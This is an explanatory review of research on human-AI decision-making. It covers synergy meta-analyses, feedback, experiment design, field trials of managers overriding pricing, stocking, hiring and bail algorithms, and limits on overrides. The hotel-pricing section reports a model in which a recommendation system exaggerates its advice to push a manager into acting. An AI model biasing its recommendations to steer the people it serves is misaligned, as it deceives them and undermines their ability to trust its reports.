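The benchmark is also demanding, because it uses whichever did better in each experiment, people alone or the AI alone. A company could match it only by knowing in advance which would do better at each task. Compared with the AI alone in every experiment, people with AI had a *g* of 0.30, with an interval that just includes zero. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show that companies would do better by removing people from every decision.

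### Adding to a stronger AI means finding its mistakes

In more than 95% of the human–AI systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To do better than a stronger AI would alone, that person has to correct more mistakes than they introduce.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants for both:

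| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, overrides of correct AI advice outnumbered corrections of the AI's mistakes by 4 per 100 reviews. In the bird task, corrections outnumbered overrides of correct advice by 17 per 100 birds. The AI was wrong on 27 of every 100 birds, so participants must have corrected at least 17 of those mistakes.

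The hotel task shows how hard it is to improve on a stronger AI. If people's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, they would disagree on about 48 of every 100 reviews, and the AI would be right on 33 of those. To beat the AI, a participant would have to override it on more of the 15 reviews it got wrong than of the 33 it got right. Overriding a random 22% of the disagreements would give a final accuracy of 69%, the same as the participants achieved. Participants may have had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they could have reached this accuracy without it.

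Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Malone makes the same point in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The bird result supports part of this, since people who settled disagreements with the AI at random would have scored between 73% and 81%. But the meta-analysis compares different tasks, and people might also do well on birds because the AI's mistakes are easier to see there.

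*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides more direct evidence by re-analysing a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues question by question. In the experiment, 1,621 people classified product reviews or answered logic questions, some with fixed AI advice and explanations. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. Almost all of the benefit came from following the AI when it was right. People achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

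An alternative is to decide beforehand who handles which cases. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work this way. In one, an AI classified the images for which its estimated confidence was higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, people edited summaries an AI had drafted, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote themselves. Three experiments are too few to show that dividing the work is generally better.

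### Does the result hold for generative AI?

The 2024 meta-analysis covers AI systems much older than today's, and most of them were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pool experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier work. The October 2026 results are similar:

| | Mostly older AI (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
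| Against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The first generative-AI figure comes from 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, but the second comes from only 171 comparisons, because few researchers measured the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI checked the figures from another 30 and found no errors.

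*AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of its experiments probably used models weaker than current ones. As models improve, AI alone will outperform people alone on more tasks, and the earlier data showed that people's involvement hurt results most on such tasks. However, results in that data improved from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. There is no sign in the new figure of −0.35 that this improvement has continued, though the two sets of experiments differ too much for a firm comparison.

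Talking with an AI might help people more than getting fixed advice from it. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed ChatBench, the data Kong and colleagues used, which comes from a quiz where people could question a chatbot. They estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and that the weaker Llama model raised it by 16. People improved even on questions the AI could not answer alone.

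Whether this counts as synergy depends on how researchers score the chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann put GPT-4o's accuracy alone at 71%, below that of people using it, while Kong and colleagues put it at 88.4%, slightly above that of people using it. The two papers used different parts of the data and may have scored the AI's answers differently. A company comparing its managers with a chatbot would face the same problem, and should test the chatbot with the instructions the company would give it if no manager were involved.

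### Feedback on whether decisions were right

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's explanations or confidence did not significantly affect synergy. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn how to use this information. They re-analysed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included outcome feedback, which tells participants the right answer after they decide. Participants typically made 30 decisions in a single session, without practice.

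The table shows Berger and colleagues' estimates of *g* against the better of the two alone, for experiments in which people saw explanations.

| Explanations shown | Comparisons | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A manager who gets no feedback can judge only whether an explanation sounds convincing. Feedback might help her notice, for example, that an ordering system's explanations mention last year's sales whenever it gets a new product wrong. When people saw no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

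The pattern is only a correlation, because none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback. The experiments with feedback may have used easier tasks, or tasks at which people were better than the AI. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for each factor in the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. This makes some simple alternative explanations less likely, but it can't rule out unrecorded factors or several factors acting together. The figure of 0.30 also rests on few comparisons, and its interval includes zero.

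Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one of the ten with feedback, suggests that feedback has limits. Participants could learn how often the AI was right, yet those given the AI's advice did worse than people alone on every question it got wrong. People may learn from feedback how far to trust an AI in general before they learn to recognise its individual mistakes.

Averages over a whole session could hide some learning, and only three of the ten studies reported how people's use of the AI changed during the session. Berger and colleagues examined three datasets that recorded each decision. Participants learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals about its performance. Managers often lack such signals, for example about the loans they refuse.

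### When an experiment can't show that people chose badly

Researchers often describe participants who follow wrong advice as biased or over-reliant. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that many experiments don't support this conclusion. Researchers can show that a participant decided badly only if they gave her enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision. She needs to know the options, how the researchers will score her, and enough about the cases to estimate the chance of each outcome.

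The main example is an imagined experiment on booking flights. Participants know that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and they lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or reject a punctual one. They also see the AI's "confidence" without a clear explanation of what it measures, and they are not told how often flights are delayed.

The share of flights that are delayed, which participants weren't told, can change whether they should follow a warning. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, 80% of its warnings are right, and participants should follow them. If only 10% are delayed, the AI gives correct warnings for 8 of every 100 flights and false warnings for 18, so participants should usually book despite a warning. A participant who followed every warning would look over-reliant in the second case,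 even though she had no way of knowing that delays were rare.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 evaluated how well people decided. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to justify such conclusions in at least one version of the experiment. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged decisions by a different standard from the one that determined participants' pay. A participant on a flat fee, for example, earns nothing extra for checking the AI's advice.

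The objection doesn't undermine the main result of the meta-analysis. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show whether AI made decisions more or less accurate, even if participants lacked information. But the objection does weaken the usual explanation for the result, that people are poor at weighing advice. Some participants may have weighed it sensibly and still lost accuracy because they had to guess how often the AI was wrong on cases like theirs.

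Many managers are in the same position, so the experiments may still predict how they will perform. But the remedy would be different. A company would first tell its managers how accurate the system is on each type of case, and would blame their judgement only if they still overrode it badly.

### Measuring what happens after the first session

Of the 370 comparisons in the 2024 meta-analysis, 332 came from studies with a single session. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials published since 2023 and found that only 51 examined whether the effect changed with use or persisted after people lost access.

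Their July 2026 recommendations divide the effect of AI into four parts. Suppose a company measures the accuracy of four groups of managers in the same month:

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 70% |
| Using it for the first time | 78% |
| Have used it for six months | 75% |
| Used it for six months and have just lost it | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 8 points. The habituation effect is the change from repeated use, here a loss of 3 points. The two add up to the global effect, a gain of 5 points, which most trials try to measure. The skilling effect is the difference between managers who have lost the AI and those who never had it. Here it is a loss of 4 points, which would be evidence that using the AI had weakened the first group's own judgement.

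A company that knew only the global effect would see a useful system and might leave it alone. If it also knew about the loss from habituation, it would know to look for a problem, but not which one. Managers might have begun to accept every recommendation, or they might have tired of the advice and stopped reading it. Override rates and interviews could help the company find out which had happened. If the AI instead did harm at first and helped later, the company could train managers on practice cases before they used it on real ones.

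To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to have the AI throughout, never have it, or start or stop using it at different times. A common alternative is to randomize whether the recommendation is shown for each decision. This can give the wrong answer because everyone gets partial exposure to the AI. Suppose long use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow an AI that is right 80% of the time. A long trial that showed the recommendation on half of the decisions would understate the AI's benefit by about 6 points, according to Wang and Baiocchi's formula.

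In the paper's simulation of this kind of growing reliance, the proposed design estimated the global effect more accurately than the alternative only with about 175 or more participants. If long use raised compliance by 5 points instead of 20, the design needed about 3,700 participants, more than most companies could supply. It also assumes that the AI stays the same during the trial and that participants don't influence one another. Managers who share an office probably do, so a company might have to assign whole branches to each schedule. It would also have to postpone updates to the AI, or it couldn't tell whether a change in overrides came from the managers' experience or from the new version.

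## Whether overrides improve results in working organisations

A company's records show how a manager's overrides turned out, but not what would have happened if she had followed the recommendations. Comparing the cases she overrode with those where she followed the system is an unreliable test of whether overriding helped, because she chose which cases to override and the two groups usually differ in other ways too.

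### Why comparing overridden and followed cases misleads

Suppose the manager of the car-parts shop makes 1,000 yes-or-no stocking decisions in a year and overrides the system on 100 of them, mostly for new products.

| | Decisions | Manager right | System would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| She followed the system | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| She overrode it | 100 | 60% | 40% |

The manager's overrides add 20 right decisions, because she is right on 60 of the 100 products where she overrides the system, and the system would have been right on only 40. Head office might still conclude that her overrides do harm, because she is right 90% of the time when she doesn't override. Comparing profits can mislead in the other direction. If she orders extra stock only of bestsellers, those orders will make money even if the system's smaller orders would have made more.

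Head office often can't fill in the last column because nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out, as with refused loans. If the manager orders 110 sets of brake pads instead of 140 and sells them all, nobody knows how many more she could have sold.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) examines overrides at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Sales at prices that managers had overridden brought in about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit, which is less than half as much profit per euro of revenue as other sales. But managers often step in when a product is selling badly, and such a product might have earned little at any price. When the company blocked overrides at random, profit did not change significantly.

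Randomly blocking some overrides can show whether they improve results, because chance, not the manager, decides which ones take effect. Where a company or court can't do this, researchers look for something close to random assignment, such as a rota that assigns cases to whichever judge is on duty. Sales forecasts are easier to study because the company can compare both the system's forecast and the manager's with actual sales, provided it didn't run out of stock.

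### Merchants who kept products the system would have removed

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its system flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores, using data such as local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history. The merchants, who choose what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*.

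For each product, the retailer followed the system in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant in the other 85%. The trial lasted 12 months, and the main analysis covers about 4,400 products that the system had flagged in at least 30 stores.

Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline, and the system made better decisions about those. For products that were new to the market, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University.

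The retailer's system has little sales history to learn from when a part is new, but merchants told the researchers that they often discussed early demand with their suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts from a dealer, who buys them from the original manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore sees early demand that doesn't appear in the retailer's data. Merchants have less to add on old parts, because the system has years of sales data for them.

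*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* finds that, in sales between businesses, a model of salespeople's own pricing usually led to higher profits than the salespeople did, because it priced more consistently. Human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

### Adjusting the forecast instead of the decision

In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast for a product. An algorithm then used that forecast to manage the stock. Compared with full automation, the merchants' adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average.

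The study covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, by roughly 15% on average. They intervened more often than the merchants who lowered profit in the 2020 experiment.

New products cannot explain the different results, since they made up only 3% of the range in the later study. Merchants also raised profit on established products with high margins. The stage at which they intervened is a more likely explanation. When a supplier tells a merchant that demand for a part is rising, she doesn't learn how demand differs between stores. The algorithm can combine the supplier's information with its data on each store if she changes the forecast, but if she has to decide store by store, her own guesses replace that data.

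This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also differed in their products and systems, and neither randomly assigned some merchants to change forecasts and others to change final decisions.

The gains were also concentrated in high-margin products. When Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by gross margin (unit sales multiplied by profit per unit), the top fifth produced 97% of the total gain. Adjustments slightly reduced profit on some low-margin products. Adjustments helped more with new products and with parts from large suppliers. The researchers' explanation is that merchants do best when they have a reason to make an effort, a gap in the data to fill and a good source of information.

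An adjustment can reflect real information and still make a forecast worse. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 140 brake pads and the shop will sell 110. Any revised forecast between 80 and 140 is an improvement, but a manager who cuts it to 70 has overreacted to correct information. Across many products, the effect of adjustments is:

change in error variance = variance of the adjustments + 2 × covariance between the adjustments and the system's errors

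The error is the forecast minus actual demand. The first term, the variance of the adjustments, always makes forecasts worse. The second improves them when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, because the covariance is then negative. In the experiment, the variance of the adjustments was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the error variance fell by about 1,770. If the covariance had been half as large, the same amount of adjusting would have made forecasts less accurate.

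Profit and forecast accuracy did not always improve together. For parts from large suppliers, adjustments raised profit by an especially large amount but did not significantly improve accuracy. This can happen partly because a forecasting error of ten units affects profit much more for a part that earns €50 than for one that earns €1.

Most studies of forecasts measure only accuracy. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when large. A company could therefore ask managers for stronger evidence to raise a forecast than to lower it.

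### Blocking managers' discounts at Zalando

At Zalando, an algorithm sets prices by default, and category managers can override them with larger discounts. The managers know their part of the fashion market well and may notice a trend before it shows up in the sales data. But they apply the same discount to a product in every country, while the algorithm sets each country's price separately.

Huelden and colleagues, three of whom worked for Zalando, first tested only the managers' discounts that looked least promising. They ranked the proposals by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price, and took the bottom half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the company blocked the proposed discounts in a random half of the product groups, without the category managers' knowledge.

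Blocking these discounts raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. That percentage is so large partly because these products would have earned little with the discounts, and one half of them would have made a loss on average. The benefit of blocking was 58% smaller for the better-ranked half of these proposals than for the worse-ranked half.

The researchers had picked the discounts most likely to fail, so these results could not show whether managers' discounts were harmful in general. The company therefore ran a trial with about 650,000 products in eight countries. For 13 days, it blocked every proposed discount in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table shows the effect on products for which managers had proposed a discount.

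| Outcome | Effect of blocking all discounts |
|---|---|
| Price | 14% higher |
| Units sold | 39% lower |
| Revenue | 38% lower |
| Profit | No significant change |

The average effect on profit combined different effects for good and bad discounts. Blocking discounts with above-median predictions reduced profit, so the managers had been right to intervene. Blocking the rest appeared to increase profit, but in this trial the increase could have been due to chance. The same ranking had already identified harmful discounts in the earlier trial.

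Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm's safety limits explain why it didn't choose a manager's price itself, even when the company's software can predict that the price will do well. To guard against bad forecasts, the algorithm can only change a price by a certain amount each week, and its discounts are capped. A manager who sees a style going out of fashion can cut the price further than these limits allow. This explanation is plausible, but the trials did not vary the limits to test it.

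Both trials lasted only about two weeks, which may have made discounts look worse than they were. A store that keeps its coats at full price can make more profit per sale this week but have unsold coats when the season ends. A longer trial would show whether the higher prices had only postponed the discounts.

### Managers who cut prices too soon at Zara

At the fashion retailer Zara, a system recommends prices during clearance sales, and a manager for each country decides whether to use them. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied seven sales campaigns from 2010 to 2013. A 2008 pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, but when Zara introduced the system more widely, managers followed the recommendations less often than the company expected.

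In the winter 2010 campaign, managers followed 61% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% in franchise countries. Managers often overrode the system by cutting prices it recommended leaving alone. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut managers made was about 20%.

Before Zara had the system, managers usually cut a price if the stock seemed likely to outlast the sale. They appear to have kept this habit, since the chance of an override rose by about one percentage point for each extra week the stock was likely to last. But selling everything does not always earn the most. If a shop can sell 80 of its 100 coats at €60 or all 100 at €45, the higher price brings in €4,800 and the lower one €4,500. The managers' pay depended on revenue, so a conflicting incentive does not explain the price cuts.

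Workload also affected how often managers overrode the system. When there were more prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores overrode it more often, and franchise managers somewhat less often. Zara's own managers seem to have relied on old habits when busy, while franchise managers relied more on the system.

Zara then began showing managers how much revenue they were earning relative to the full-price value of their stock, but this made no clear difference. A year later, it added the same figure for the previous year's sale. Franchise managers' use of the recommendations then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with that of managers of Zara's own stores. The increase was largest among those who had overridden the system most. Zara made these changes for everyone at once, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

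IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who overrode the system more often earned less revenue. Those managers also worked in different countries, so the study does not establish that the overrides reduced revenue. A country with badly placed stores, for example, could have both low revenue and a worried manager who cuts prices early. The 5.8% gain in the pilot measures the benefit of using the system instead of the old method, not the effect of overrides.

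### When leaving a price alone is an override

Many of Zara's managers overrode the system by changing a price they should have left alone, but hotel managers can override a system by doing nothing. If the system recommends raising a room's price from €100 to €108 and the manager doesn't act, the price stays at €100. That counts as an override even if the manager agrees with the recommendation or hasn't read it.

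In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied detailed records of hotel-room prices and found that the effort of changing prices affected managers' decisions. Managers had difficulty keeping up with the number of recommendations, according to *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from Wagner's university, PLUS. A manager who receives 300 recommended price changes in a day and has time for 60 has an override rate of at least 80%, even if she agrees with all of them. Trusting the algorithm more would not help her much, but automatic approval of routine changes might.

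It can be sensible for a manager to ignore small recommended price changes. Near the best price, the loss from a wrong price grows roughly with the square of the error. If a price that is €10 off costs the hotel €5 in profit, one that is €2 off costs it only 20 cents. If changing the price takes effort worth €1 to the manager, she is better off ignoring any recommended change smaller than about €4.50. But if she ignores small changes day after day, the price can end up badly out of date.

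The hotel doesn't bear the manager's effort in the same way, which puts her in conflict with a system that aims only for profit. In Garcia and colleagues' model, this conflict leads the system to bias its recommendations. Suppose the current price is €100, the best price is €108, and the manager changes a price only if the recommendation is at least €10 away from it. An honest recommendation of €108 would leave the price at €100. A recommendation of €110 would get her to change the price to €110, which is closer to the best price but still wrong. This invented example shows one way exaggeration could raise profit, but exaggeration also gives managers good reason to distrust the system.

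The hotel evidence comes from pricing records and a model of how managers behave, not from a randomised trial. A manager who left a price unchanged might, for example, have known about a cancelled conference. But Huelden and colleagues describe the study as finding that managers' private information, actual or supposed, did not necessarily lead to better prices than the algorithm's.

Managers can also override a recommendation by changing when an order is placed. A seminar abstract from the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022) describes store managers who used an automatic replenishment system. They repeatedly delayed recommended orders and rushed to place orders the system hadn't recommended. When they did place a recommended order, they tended to increase it. Records of order sizes would show only the increases, so the company would also have to count late orders and orders that managers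 never placed.

### Managers who overrule a job test

Hiring is harder to study than pricing, because a company can't employ the same person both with and without an override. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied managers at 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test, a statistical tool that predates today's language models, rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one.

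The test seems to have been useful, since employees stayed about 15% longer in their jobs after companies introduced it. To assess the overrides, the researchers compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from. Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner on average. If managers mostly overruled the test because they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have hired better people.

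This comparison avoids the mistake of judging each exception by how that person turned out. That would be a mistake because a manager who rightly hires the best of several yellow applicants may still get someone who leaves earlier than a typical green one. But the companies did not assign managers to offices at random, so unrecorded differences between offices could explain part of the result. Length of employment is also just one measure of a good hire, and a manager might reasonably choose someone who works well with customers but is likely to leave sooner.

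In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser and colleagues tested two algorithms, one simple and one more sophisticated, for deciding which premises a city department should inspect. Both predicted violations better than the department's existing method, but its results did not improve, because inspectors often used their authority to inspect other premises instead.

Some of these overrides served other aims of the department. An inspector might save travel time by visiting a low-risk restaurant next door to the last one. Such a choice could be reasonable even if it finds fewer violations. An algorithm that ranked premises by both risk and distance would make it easier to tell whether inspectors still had good reasons to override it.

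### Why a few bail judges beat the algorithm

Bail decisions have the same hidden-outcome problem as lending, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes this as one of the main difficulties in comparing judges with algorithms.

When courts assign cases close to randomly, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Researchers can use what happened when lenient judges released people to estimate what similar defendants detained by a strict judge would have done if released. They can then estimate whether the strict judge's overrides prevented more misconduct than following the algorithm would have, without detaining more people unnecessarily.

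Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used quasi-random variation of this kind in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges appear to have been more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers could not randomly make some judges more attentive or less impressionable. But it fits the forecasting experiments in an earlier section, in which people did better when they departed from an algorithm only on the basis of information it didn't have.

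Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts that the algorithm lacks, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse, from noise, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness. A judge may find it hard to tell remorse from a good courtroom manner. The extra information therefore helps her only if she can tell which details matter.

The algorithms in this field are not especially powerful. Most tools that courts use rely on older statistical methods, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure. A score of 0.7 means if one defendant goes on to commit the predicted misconduct and another doesn't, the tool gives the first a higher risk score 70% of the time. A tool can therefore outperform most judges' overrides and still make many mistakes.

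A judge may also have aims that the algorithm ignores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges may consider deterrence or punishment as well as risk. In their review, they also find that judges often override these tools, and that the tools have so far had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing decisions.

### A banker's final say over investment advice

An override can affect both the quality of a company's advice and whether customers follow it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) measured both effects at a large German savings bank, where customers received advice on investing in personal loans. A neural network estimated each borrower's risk of default, and its predictions were correct for about 73% of loans not used to train it.

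In 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing an AI's risk estimate. Their final decisions on whether to recommend each investment matched the AI's recommendations 70% of the time. The bankers did not see those recommendations, so the cases where they differed are a slightly unusual kind of override.

The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because each recommendation had only two options, the bankers must have been right in about 13 or 14 of every 30 cases where they disagreed with the AI. Their overrides had no clear effect on accuracy, though a study of 27 bankers and 24 loans could have missed a modest loss.

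The researchers then recruited customers at two branches and, for each of ten loans, gave them €100 to invest or keep. A random draw later determined which participants received real payouts. The customers made an initial decision on each loan, received advice and decided again. Some learned that the advice came from an AI, others that it came from a banker working with an AI, and the rest that it came from a banker. The analysis covers 130 customers.

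Customers were about 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice from a banker working with the AI than advice from the AI alone, after the researchers adjusted for differences in the advice itself. On the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time when it came from the banker and AI and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone, so the banker's involvement must have changed how they reacted to it.

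Hiding the AI's role made no significant difference, which suggests that customers did not expect a banker and AI together to do better than a banker alone. The effect was clearest for riskier loans. In a later online experiment with 100 participants, the researchers gave both groups the same advice and told them it was right 70% of the time. They found that the banker's involvement worked mainly by increasing emotional trust, rather than by making people think the advice was more accurate.

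The extra trust helped customers in this case because the advice was fairly good. It was right on seven of the ten loans whether or not bankers had been involved. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers who received advice from a banker and AI earned 45% more from their final decisions than those advised by the AI alone. That figure comes from an average of logarithms, which gives total losses very heavy weight. If the groups differed only in how often customers lost the whole €100, about eight fewer such losses in every 100 decisions would produce the 45% figure. The gain in euros may therefore have been much smaller.

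The researchers showed customers the bankers' most common recommendation for each loan but presented it as one banker's advice. A majority view is usually steadier than one person's, so customers of an individual banker might receive worse advice and trust it just as much. If the banker made the advice worse, the same emotional trust would lead more customers to follow her mistakes.

A bank could get much of the benefit if a banker presented the AI's advice and rarely changed it. But the experiment doesn't show whether customers would still trust the banker if they knew the banker couldn't override the AI. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a related study of a robo-adviser, an automated service that recommends when to rebalance a portfolio. Investors kept the final say, which cost them very little compared with full automation.

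### Results by setting

| Setting | Method | Effect of overrides | When they helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing car parts from stores | Company ignored overrides in random stores | Profitability 5.77% lower | New products |
| Adjusting demand forecasts for spare parts | Randomised trial | Profit 4.92% higher | High-margin products, new products and large suppliers |
| Demand forecasts in six studies | Comparison of both forecasts with sales | More accurate for just over half of products | Downward adjustments, especially large ones |
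| Discounts at Zalando | Company blocked discounts at random | Higher revenue, no significant change in profit | Discounts with above-median predicted margins |
| Clearance prices at Zara | Company records | Lower revenue where overrides were common, but cause unproven | Not established |
| Hotel-room prices | Pricing records and a model | Managers changed prices too seldom | Not established |
| Hiring for service jobs | Comparison of managers with similar applicants | Employees left sooner | Not established |
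| City inspections | Pilot of two algorithms | Better predictions did not lead to better results | Some served other aims |
| Bail | Quasi-random variation | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm | Judges who used relevant private information |
| Investment advice at a savings bank | Bankers' advice compared with the AI's, and a randomised trial with customers | No significant change in accuracy, but customers followed the advice more | Trust rose most for riskier loans |

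## Limits and cut-offs that organisations set on overrides

Overrides raised profit in some of these organisations and lowered it in others. Banning them prevents the harmful overrides but also the useful ones. Some companies have tried allowing overrides within limits, such as by capping how many recommendations a person can override or giving people only the cases where the AI is unsure.

### Two overrides per machine

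*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a limit on overrides at a large Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines and about 4,000 products. An AI system sets how much of each product to put in each machine. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. The first group could not override the system, and the second could override it freely. The third could make at most two downward overrides (reductions in the amount of a product) per machine.

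| Compared with no overrides | Stock | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm |

The free overrides probably lost the company money. Suppose a machine holds €500 of stock and sells €1,000 of drinks and snacks a month, of which €400 is profit. A 1.19% drop in sales would reduce profit by €4.76 a month, and the machine would hold €9.75 less stock. The savings from holding less stock would offset the lost profit only if holding goods for a month cost about half their value.

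A limit can help because it makes workers choose which overrides to make. Suppose a worker wants to cut six products in one machine. The two cuts she is surest about would save €3 each, the next two would make no difference, and the last two would lose €4 each because those products would sell out. With no limit, she makes all six cuts and loses €2. With a limit of two, she makes only the two she is surest about and gains €6. She gets this gain only if the cuts she is surest about are the ones that save money. If she picked two of the six at random, she would still lose money on average, though less than with no limit.

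The vending workers with a limit seem to have chosen their overrides well. They reduced stock by about two-thirds as much as the group with unrestricted overrides. If their overrides had been no better than the other group's, sales should also have fallen by about two-thirds as much, or 0.78%. Zhao and colleagues also estimated the effect of the overrides themselves and confirmed that workers with a limit picked better products to override.

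The gains were largest for experienced workers, for products that gave workers a stronger incentive, and for products whose sales were still growing. The last result resembles the car-parts experiments, in which merchants' judgement was most useful for new products. In a simulation, a policy tailored to each worker raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but the company has not tried the policy with real workers.

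The policy is cheap because it requires no new algorithm or training. But the experiment tested only one limit, so it can't show whether a limit of one or four overrides would have worked better. The right number probably depends on how many products a machine holds and how often the system is wrong. A company would also have to decide which direction of override to limit. The experiment limited downward overrides, which can leave a machine without a product that customers want.

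### When to save an override for later

The vending workers had a separate limit for each machine, so they had no reason to save an override for the next machine. A manager who gets a few overrides per quarter has to consider whether a better use for one will come up later. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out the best way to use such an allowance.

In their model, a person makes a series of decisions and has a fixed number of overrides. Each time, she sees how much she would gain by overriding the default, and either uses an override or saves it. Without a limit, she should override whenever there is a gain. With a limit, she should override only if:

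gain now ≥ expected future gains if she saves the override − expected future gains if she uses it

Suppose head office allows the manager of the car-parts shop one override per quarter, and she makes one large order each month. In half of the months, an override would gain nothing. In the other half, the gain is equally likely to be any amount from €0 to €100.

In March, the last month, the manager should use the override for any gain, because she can't save it for later. An override still unused in March is therefore worth €25 on average, half the average gain of €50. So in February, she should use it only for a gain of at least €25.

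To find the threshold for January, she needs to know what an override is worth at the start of February. Half of the time, February offers no gain and she keeps an override worth €25. When there is a gain, it is below €25 a quarter of the time, and she again keeps the override. Otherwise, the gain is between €25 and €100, or €62.50 on average, and she takes it:

value in February = 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × (0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 62.5) = 39.06

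In January, she should therefore override only for a gain of about €39 or more. The same method gives the thresholds for longer periods.

| Decisions left, including this one | Smallest gain worth an override | Chance of using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any gain | 50% |
| 2 | €25 | 38% |
| 3 | €39 | 30% |
| 4 | €48 | 26% |
| 10 | €72 | 14% |

Over three months, a manager who follows these thresholds gains about €48 on average, compared with €44 if she uses the override at the first opportunity. Over ten months, the figures are €74 and €50, so waiting for a larger gain helps more when the budget has to last longer. A larger budget lowers the threshold. If she has two overrides in January instead of one, she should use the first for any gain above €11.

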